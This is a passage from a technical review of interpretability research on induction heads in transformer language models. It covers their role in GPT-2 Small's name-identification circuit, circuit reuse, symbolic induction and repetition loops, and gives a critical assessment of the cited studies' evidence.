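The other 13 heads are eight backup name movers, two heads that suppress the predicted name, and three that match repeated names less cleanly.

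If heads 5.5 and 6.9 only copied, they would make the model more likely to predict "went" right after the second "John", which wouldn't help it predict the word after "to". The model computes that prediction from the residual stream at "to", so an induction head's output at "John" can affect it only if a later head moves the information there. This output therefore has no direct effect on the logit for "Mary", even if the model depends on it heavily.

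### Tracing the circuit backwards

The researchers found these connections by path patching. They paired each sentence with a version containing three unrelated names, none repeated. They then ran the model on the original sentence, replacing one head's output with its output from the three-name version, but let only chosen later components receive the change. A connection mattered if this shrank the gap between the two names' logits.

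The search started at the logits, where only a few heads in the last layers, including the name movers, had a large direct effect. Patching the name movers' queries led to the four S-inhibition heads, and patching those heads' values led to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching the induction heads' keys at "went" led to previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11.

The last step is good causal evidence that a pretrained model uses the two-layer mechanism on natural sentences. The position-based circuit would instead work through the induction heads' queries, but the researchers found no significant effect when they patched the queries of heads 5.5 and 6.9. They didn't check the heads' weights for the same connection.

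It also makes sense that the circuit includes head 5.5 but not head 5.1, which does little induction unless more than one token matches. Here only "John" matches, because the first "John" follows "and" and the second follows a comma.

The induction heads share their role with the duplicate-token heads, and the circuit needs both groups to do the task well. Removing induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 and two weaker ones from the circuit cut the gap between the names to 0.97. Restoring only 5.5 raised it to 2.12, and restoring only 6.9 raised it to 1.46. Removing the duplicate-token heads instead cut the gap to 0.60.

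### What the induction heads pass on

The S-inhibition heads could reduce the name movers' attention to the name "John", or to the position where "John" first appeared. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. The table shows the resulting gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John".

| Name signal | Correct position signal | Reversed position signal |
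|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John", while reversing the name signal alone only halves the gap. With $p$ equal to 1 for a correct position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $n$ equal to 1, 0 or −1 for the three name signals, the gap is roughly

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,n$$

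The position signal comes from the induction and duplicate-token heads. Reversing this signal in their outputs reduced the gap at least 88% as much as reversing it in the S-inhibition heads' outputs. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect. The circuit therefore uses these heads mainly to identify where the repeated name appeared.

The researchers couldn't determine what the position signal represents. Adding text at the start of the sentence didn't change the result, so they suspected the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John".

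Kissane and colleagues found a different answer with their SAEs. They removed each feature in layer 5 and found three whose removal noticeably reduced the gap between the names. All three respond to repeated words that earlier came just before or just after "and". The signal therefore seems to encode whether the repeated name came before or after "and" in "Mary and John", which is enough to distinguish the two names.

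They tested this without the SAEs, by replacing the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. One set of sentences had different names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept the repeated name's place relative to "and". This preserved 93% of the gap, measured against setting the outputs to zero, so the distance between the two mentions can't be the main signal. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved just 43%, which means the signal isn't simply whether the name came first or second.

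An induction head might produce part of this signal by ordinary copying. In "John and Mary went", the word after the first "John" is "and", but in "Mary and John went" it is "went". A head that copies that word would therefore produce different outputs in the two cases. Neither study tested this explanation.

### How much the circuit explains

*Interpretability in the Wild* measures the circuit's faithfulness by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The logit gap between the names is then 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56.

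That figure doesn't show that the circuit includes every important head. A smaller version, without the backup heads and several others, came even closer to the full model, differing by only 0.1. A stricter test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should then do equally well. The circuit passed this test when the heads were chosen at random, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the two gaps differ by up to 3.09. The full model evidently has ways to do the task that the circuit leaves out.

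The 87% also depends on how the researchers ablated the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that other reasonable methods give scores above 100% or below 0%. For example, ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, gave a median well above 100%, so the circuit separated the names more strongly than the full model did. Scores also varied widely between sentences, and the average doesn't show that the circuit explains many of them badly.

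There may be no single correct ablation method, because different ablations test different claims. Replacing activations with their averages over three-name sentences preserves the information that the next word should be a name, while zero ablation removes it. The 87% figure therefore measures how well the circuit chooses between the names when the model is already going to produce one.

The account also correctly predicts that repeating both names will cause errors, since the model is supposed to find the answer by detecting which name is repeated. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 Small prefer the wrong name, "John", 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so extra text alone doesn't explain the errors.

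### The same heads in other tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a model uses the same heads for different tasks. If it used different heads for each, a circuit for one kind of sentence would be of limited interest. They compared the name task with a question about coloured objects. For example, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Small does poorly on the colour task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, where they first reproduced the name circuit.

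At the second "pencil", duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 attend to the first "pencil", and induction heads such as 9.3 attend to the token after it. "Content gatherer" heads then carry information about the pencil to the end of the prompt, where mover heads copy a colour. The signal from the induction heads helps the model find the right answer in this task, whereas in the name task it helps rule out the wrong one.

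The two circuits contain 32 different heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) are in both. Only the name task uses three inhibition heads and a head that suppresses the wrong name, and only the colour task uses three content gatherers. The exact percentage depends on the cut-off, which was the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching.

GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although it always chose one of the three listed colours. The three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the suppressing head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit.

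This is good evidence that the mover heads respond to the same kind of inhibition signal in both tasks. It isn't evidence that the model could have produced that signal on its own, because the researchers used the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend. They also intervened after the induction heads, so the experiment doesn't test whether those heads have the same function in both tasks.

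The circuits for two other tasks overlap much less with the name circuit. In one task, the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Only three of this circuit's 18 components are also in the name circuit, and all three are induction heads. The circuit's induction heads attend from the second "17" to "32". Copying "32" would give a wrong answer, and later MLPs do most of the computation that finds a larger number. The other task, naming a country's capital, reuses some mover heads but no induction heads, as expected, since the prompt has no repeated word to match.

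Reuse is harder to establish in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the name task with the ten for the colour task. The two sets shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, though some of the XL heads for the name task also acted as movers on the colour task. Merullo and colleagues didn't trace these circuits back to the induction heads, so the two tasks might still share induction heads in larger models.

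### Induction over abstract patterns

Yang and colleagues propose that large models also apply induction to abstract patterns. Their main task uses random tokens arranged in an ABA or ABB pattern. After "fox tin fox" and "cup oak cup", for example, "pen sky" should be followed by "pen". No earlier "pen" or "sky" exists to match, so literal induction can't find the answer. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gets 95% of these problems right after two examples. They describe three stages:

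1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example. At the second "fox", they attend to the first and write something like "this is A", whatever the token.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the last item of each earlier example and predict that A comes next.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the token that plays the role of A in the current example, "pen", and copy it. These are not necessarily the retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues found with needle-in-a-haystack tests.

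To identify the heads that carry abstract variables, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules. A shortened pair looks like this:

| Prompt | Example | Incomplete item | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | fox tin fox | pen sky | pen |
| ABB | tin fox fox | sky pen | pen |

They copied a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the output means "pen", the answer should stay the same. If it means "repeat the second item", the answer should change to "sky". The score is the change in the logit difference between these answers:

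$$s = \big(\text{logit}_{\text{sky}} - \text{logit}_{\text{pen}}\big)_{\text{patched}} - \big(\text{logit}_{\text{sky}} - \text{logit}_{\text{pen}}\big)_{\text{original}}$$

If "pen" leads by 3.0 before the patch and by 0.5 after it, the head scores 2.5. The test for retrieval heads instead keeps the rule the same and swaps the two tokens in the incomplete item.

Each test picked out relatively few heads, and the types of head appeared in the expected order of layers. Ablating the top-scoring heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Ablating the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all the model's heads had been ablated. The outputs of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads still contain some information about the particular tokens, so the separation between tokens and variables isn't perfect.

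Yang and colleagues extended the work to 13 models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and to analogies between words and between strings of letters. They found robust evidence for the three stages in every family except GPT-2, where the results were equivocal.

Symbolic induction scores in the Llama model barely correlated with prefix-matching scores (0.13) but correlated strongly with a measure of how well heads carry function vectors (FVs) (0.82). Yang and colleagues' conclusion that symbolic and standard induction heads are disjoint sets is too strong, because a few heads could do both even if the correlation across thousands of heads is weak. The strong correlation suggests that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are largely the same heads, at least on this task. If so, removing FV heads may harm few-shot accuracy partly because it removes a form of induction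 that the random-token test can't detect.

Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* further supports this link. Across three model families, individual heads in the circuit contributed up to eight times as much with ten examples as with one. Scaled-up function vectors inserted into prompts with no examples largely replaced the induction stage, raising accuracy to as much as 86%.

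Models can also solve the task without symbolic induction heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small on ABA and ABB patterns. These models developed symbol abstraction heads, but selected the answer by rotating the representations of the two candidate tokens to put the correct one where the output layers could read it. The prompts contained only one example, which may have made the models less likely to learn induction over a series of examples.

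Li and Webb also show that high accuracy alone isn't evidence of abstract variables. They replaced the representation of A with that of B, or the reverse, and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. When models trained with 100 tokens and two rules first reached 95% accuracy, they switched only 5% of the time, compared with 95% for models trained with ten rules. The causal tests on the Llama model are therefore much stronger evidence of abstract variables than its 95% accuracy.

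### What a copying test can miss

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 in GPT-2 Small pass the usual tests for induction heads. On repeated random tokens, both are among the model's five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and among the 20 that most strongly promote the next token. A researcher could find them by testing on random tokens, but not by looking for heads that directly raise the logit of "Mary" on the name task.

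Passing the copying test also doesn't show that a head does the matching itself. On repeated random tokens, most of the name movers and backup heads promote the next token too.

The copying test is more likely to miss a head whose output serves only as a signal to later heads, as the output of the opinion heads in the sycophancy study probably does. A definition that requires copying would exclude such a head even if it matched as accurately as head 5.5 and the model depended on it just as much.

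Tests on random tokens can also miss heads that respond only to certain words. Head 0.10 in GPT-2 Small, one of the weaker matching heads in the name circuit, attends to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name but doesn't stand out as a duplicate-token head on random tokens.

Path patching can find both kinds of head, but researchers must first choose a task and build matched prompts for it, so they find only the heads that matter for that task. Before ruling out a head with a high prefix-matching score and a low copying score, they can at least test whether later heads use its output.

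## Induction heads and repetition loops

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same passage. This happens most in small models and with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most likely next token. Induction heads could be responsible, because they continue repeated text and respond to the model's output just as they do to the prompt.

### How copying could become a loop

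When a model generates text, each token it outputs becomes part of its input. Suppose the model has written "The soup was hot. The bread was fresh." and begins its next sentence with "The soup". The hypothesis is that:

1. "Soup" has appeared before, so induction heads attend to the word that followed it, "was", and raise its logit.
2. The model outputs "was". Heads that use longer matches now favour "hot" over "fresh", because "soup was" came before "hot".
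3. The copying continues to the end of "The bread was fresh." In the earlier text, this sentence was followed by "The soup", so copying the next words starts another round.
4. Each round adds a copy, which gives the heads more earlier positions to match, all followed by the same word.

The two copies of "The soup" can have other text between them. Everything from the first copy up to the second becomes the repeating unit.

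A toy calculation shows how the probability could rise. Let $m$ be the number of earlier copies, and suppose that each matching position gets half as much attention weight as all the non-matching positions combined. Suppose also that the induction heads would add 6 to the next token's log-odds if they put all their attention on the matches, and that its log-odds would be −2 without them. Then

$$\text{log-odds} = -2 + 6 \times \frac{0.5\,m}{1 + 0.5\,m}$$

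| Earlier copies | Attention on matches | Probability of the next token | Chance of copying ten tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | Almost 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 55% |

The last column assumes that the model samples each token according to its probability. Under greedy decoding, the model would copy every token as soon as the copied token became the most likely one, which here could happen after a single copy.

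Real heads don't all respond to extra copies this way. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, gave a model a phrase repeated seven times. One induction head attended mostly to the latest copy, another to all the copies and a third to the first. A head that uses only one copy gains little from the others. When Saanum scrambled the third copy, some heads learned to ignore it, so they don't weight all earlier copies equally either.

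### Scaling down induction heads

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, argue that induction heads come to dominate the logits during repetition. They call this toxicity and measure it by comparing the size of the induction heads' combined contribution to the logits, $l_{\text{ind}}$, with that of the other heads, $l_{\text{other}}$:

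$$\tau = \frac{\lVert l_{\text{ind}} \rVert}{\lVert l_{\text{ind}} \rVert + \lVert l_{\text{other}} \rVert}$$

If the two contributions have lengths 6 and 2, $\tau$ is 0.75. The researchers treat values of at least 0.65 as toxic.

They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with prompts that ask for a word to be repeated a set number of times. Over 512 generated tokens, $\tau$ rose sharply on these prompts but stayed fairly low on two question-answering benchmarks. When $\tau$ was high, the model's predictions also narrowed more than five times as fast to a few tokens.

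A rise in $\tau$ is weak evidence that induction heads cause the loop. Repeated text gives them something to match, so their contribution should grow whether or not they keep the loop going. The model is also prompted to repeat, so its error is failing to stop. And when a single word repeats, each earlier copy is followed by the same word, so the test can't distinguish induction from simpler kinds of copying.

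To reduce toxicity, Wang and colleagues divide each induction head's output by $\log(t+c)$, where $t$ is the number of tokens generated so far and $c$ is usually 2. By their formula, the new ratio is

$$\tilde\tau = \frac{\tau}{(1-\tau)\log(t+c) + \tau}$$

After 510 tokens, the divisor is about 6.2, and a ratio of 0.80 falls to 0.39. Perplexity rose only from 2.21 to 2.25, so the change seems to do little harm to ordinary text.

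The results on repetition are inconsistent. The paper's text reports that the scaled model follows requested counts accurately up to 512, but a table gives a result of 118.9 for a target of 512. Dividing by $t$ came closer, at 186.7, although the paper calls logarithmic scaling the best option. The paper also reports that $c=1$ controls repetition too weakly and $c=10$ damages in-context learning. But after 100 tokens, the divisors for $c=1$, 2 and 10 are 4.62, 4.62 and 4.70, so any large difference between these settings must come from the first few tokens.

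The first author withdrew the paper in December 2025, commenting that it needed to be refined. A March 2026 survey, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, still uses the theory to explain repetition.

Models given this kind of prompt can also fail in the opposite way. When asked to repeat one word, they often drift into unrelated text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that long repetitions disrupt the circuit that creates attention sinks and normally directs a lot of attention to the first token. More copies therefore don't always make a loop more stable.

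### Repetition neurons

Some researchers look for the cause of loops in units smaller than attention heads. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies features, and *Repetition Neurons* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2024) studies individual neurons in the MLP layers.

Hiraoka and Inui collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. A text counted as looping if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They scored each neuron by how much its average activation rose from the 30 tokens before the second copy began to the 30 tokens after. They call the neurons with the largest increases "repetition neurons". These were most common in the last layer, with a second peak in the middle layers.

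Repetition neurons affect whether the model loops. Setting them to zero from the start of the second copy of the repeated text stopped up to 25% of loops, or 35% with the best settings, and had more effect than setting random neurons to zero. Hiraoka and Inui estimate that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of looping.

The researchers also activated repetition neurons while models were writing texts that didn't originally loop. This caused many loops, but activating random neurons caused some too, so general disruption can also make a model repeat itself. In one example, Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sinks when the researchers activated its repetition neurons. It finished its sentence, then began copying sentences from before the intervention. The neurons apparently pushed the model towards copying, while some other component, perhaps induction heads, retrieved the earlier words.

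Hiraoka and Inui looked for a connection between induction heads and repetition neurons by comparing the layers in which they appear. In Gemma-2B, both have peaks in the same two places, but induction heads are most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in the last layer. In Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, the peaks don't line up closely, although some early peaks in repetition neurons coincide with peaks in duplicate-token heads.

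This comparison is weak evidence either way. An induction head can influence neurons in any later layer, so the two can work together from different layers. In Pythia, a head's output doesn't even reach the neurons in its own layer. A better test would be to remove the induction heads and check whether the repetition neurons become less active.

### Removing heads and neurons together

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* tests both kinds of component in Llama-3.1-8B. The few-shot tasks are similar to Crosbie and Shutova's, with inputs labelled "Foo" if they follow a pattern and "Bar" if they don't. The researchers removed either the top 3% of induction heads or 250 repetition neurons from one part of the network. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with ten examples in the prompt.

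| Task | Middle-layer neurons removed: "Foo" inputs | Late-layer neurons removed: "Foo" inputs | Induction heads removed: "Foo" inputs | Induction heads removed: "Bar" inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 | +14.5 |
| One letter three times | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 | +18.7 |
| Mirrored letters | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 | +37.9 |
| Word pairs, first set | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 | +3.2 |
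| Word pairs, second set | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 | +18.3 |

Part of the damage from removing induction heads is a shift towards answering "Bar". The two classes are the same size, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the last two columns. The removal therefore lowered overall accuracy by 19 to 31 points, which is substantial but much less than the drop on "Foo" inputs alone.

Removing the induction heads and the late-layer neurons together lowered performance on "Foo" inputs by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. The researchers conclude that induction heads detect the pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which make the model repeat it. The result doesn't establish this order, because removing both groups would also lower performance more than removing either one if they worked in parallel. The confidence neurons in GPT-2 Small that depend on induction heads suggest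 that induction heads can activate later neurons, but these may not be repetition neurons.

The researchers then took 100 texts in which Llama-3.1-8B had fallen into a loop and removed components starting at the point where the repetition began. Removing the top 3% of induction heads sharply reduced repetition. This is the best evidence in a large model that induction heads contribute to loops in the model's own writing. However, removing random heads also reduced repetition to some extent, and removing more than 3% of the induction heads brought some of the repetition back.

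Removing late-layer repetition neurons cut repetition by up to 40%, but it also damaged other abilities. On translation into English, it lowered BLEU, a score based on overlap with a reference translation, by 3.6 to 12.0 points. Removing middle-layer neurons also reduced repetition, but it lowered BLEU by less than one point and had little effect on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks. Loops therefore seem to depend partly on neurons that few-shot pattern recognition hardly needs, which suggests that they are not just the model's normal pattern matching carried too far.

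Experiments on smaller models found the opposite effect. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Ablating induction heads leads to an increase in local repetition*, reports that removing the top six induction heads from GPT-2 Small raised a measure of how often tokens repeat within a short window by 0.31, while removing other heads lowered it by 0.02. Restoring the original activations reversed about 97% of the increase. The effect was largest when about four heads were removed, and it also appeared, more weakly, in GPT-2 Medium.

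At least three explanations could reconcile this with the Llama result. The measure counts any repeated token, so it can rise without the model repeating whole passages. If the project chose heads by where they attend, the six could include copy-suppression heads such as 10.7, whose removal should increase repetition. Or damage to the model may itself increase repetition, as Hiraoka and Inui saw when they activated random neurons. Such damage might also explain why repetition returned in Llama when the researchers removed more heads, although they interpret its return as a sign that only a few heads cause loops.

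### Loops from ordinary text and from repeated prompts

Loops that look alike may have different causes. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* cites Mahaut and Franzon (2025), who compared two kinds of loops in Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Some arose naturally when a model continued ordinary text, while others came from prompts that contained repeated text for the model to copy.

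Natural loops were common. They followed 98.9% of the ordinary texts in the smallest model and about 83% in the two larger ones, while repeated prompts always produced loops. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the two kinds differed in several ways:

| | Natural loops | Prompted loops |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | High from the first cycles | Low at first, rising around the second cycle |
| Attention heads | Many heads active early, with much attention on uninformative tokens | A few heads, which specialise gradually during training |
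| Random sampling | The repeated text tends to change | With several cycles in the prompt, the same text tends to return |

The prompted loops fit the induction hypothesis well. A few heads become active once there is a full copy to follow, and the model's confidence rises at the same time. Natural loops fit less well, because the model is already confident before it has several copies to match. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the model falls back on these loops when it can't find relevant context. They also found that natural repetition emerges early in training.

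The contrast between natural and prompted loops is only partial. In the smallest model, both relied on the same two heads, whose activity jumped at the second cycle. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, natural loops became more like prompted ones in later cycles. The comparison is also mostly observational. Attention patterns, probabilities and responses to sampling can suggest that two mechanisms differ, but they don't show which heads each kind of loop needs.

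### Does repetitive training text cause loops?

A rival account is that models repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, summarises the main evidence, which comes from Li and colleagues (2023). They trained GPT-2 on text sorted by how repetitive it was, and found that models trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more. To test for causation, they blocked some of the model's attention to repeated words during training.

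This account and the one based on induction heads could both be true. Repetition within a text, unlike repetition of whole documents, encourages induction heads to form, so repetitive training text could cause loops by strengthening those heads. Blocking attention to repeated words may reduce loops partly because it makes copying harder to learn.

Vera Zúñiga looked for evidence in 17 existing models. Each test started with two random tokens. The model then repeatedly picked the most likely next token, seeing only the latest two tokens each time. Zúñiga counted how many of 96 starts ended at a token that then repeated forever. In eight of the models, many starts ended at the same repeating token.

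The most useful comparison is between Pythia and GPT-Neo, two transformer families trained on the Pile.

| Model | Starts that end at the most common token | Starts that end at a token that repeats forever |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 46.4% | 5.2% |
| Pythia-1B | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 59.4% | 3.6% |

In both larger models, the most common end point is a line break. Pythia-1B usually stays there, while GPT-Neo-2.7B reaches it more often but then moves on. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text largely determines where the model ends up, and that something about the trained network determines whether it stays.

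The study therefore shows that training text and model size don't fully determine this kind of repetition. It doesn't identify the other factor, which could be the tokenizer, the order of the training data or many other choices. It also can't refute Li and colleagues' experiments, which changed the training data and measured the effect, because it only compares finished models. Removing near-duplicate documents from Pythia-410M's training data only reduced the share of starts ending at a self-repeating token from 45.8% to 42.7%. But the cleaned dataset was smaller, so the model saw much of it twice, which reintroduced repetition across training.

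The results may not apply to ordinary generation. When Vera Zúñiga let the models see the last 16 tokens instead of two, the share of starts that ended at a self-repeating token fell to zero in four of six models. The two-token test is also poorly suited to judging induction heads, because the model sees no earlier phrase to match and the only possible repeat is between the two visible tokens.

### Starting a loop and sustaining one

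The evidence links induction heads more closely to sustaining repetition loops than to starting them. A loop starts when the model returns to an earlier passage with only one copy to match, and it continues only if the model keeps copying as more copies accumulate.

Research on stopping loops during generation shows that loops depend heavily on the copies already written. In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that once a loop begins, some heads keep attending to a short stretch of recent text. Their method detects this state and deletes the repeated text from the key-value cache, the stored keys and values that later tokens attend to. It keeps the start of the prompt, a sparse sample of older text and some recent tokens that aren't part of the loop. On prompts designed to cause loops, the method reduced the share of outputs that looped by more than 90 percentage points.

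This is strong evidence that the model needs to attend to the recent copies to keep looping. It doesn't show that induction heads are responsible, because deleting text from the cache hides it from every head. Xu and colleagues also attribute some of the loop's stability to reuse of the cache. But a full cache gives the same results as recomputing every key and value, so reuse alone shouldn't make loops more likely. The cache matters more when a system saves memory by discarding the tokens that have received the least attention. The repeated tokens receive the most attention during a loop, so the system may keep them and discard the varied text that could help the model escape.

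Induction heads could also help start a loop, because one earlier match may be enough to make the model copy a passage for the first time. But the early stages of natural loops involve many heads, and activating repetition neurons can start a loop in text that wouldn't otherwise loop. Xu and colleagues also found that smaller models loop sooner and more often, which fits the idea that models repeat text when they have no better prediction.

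The Llama-3.1-8B ablation doesn't separate starting a loop from sustaining it, because the researchers removed the heads when the second copy began and left them out for the rest of the text. They could remove the heads only during the second copy, or only after the third. If induction heads mainly sustain loops, the later removal should still break the loop, but after the brief early removal the model should often be able to start another.
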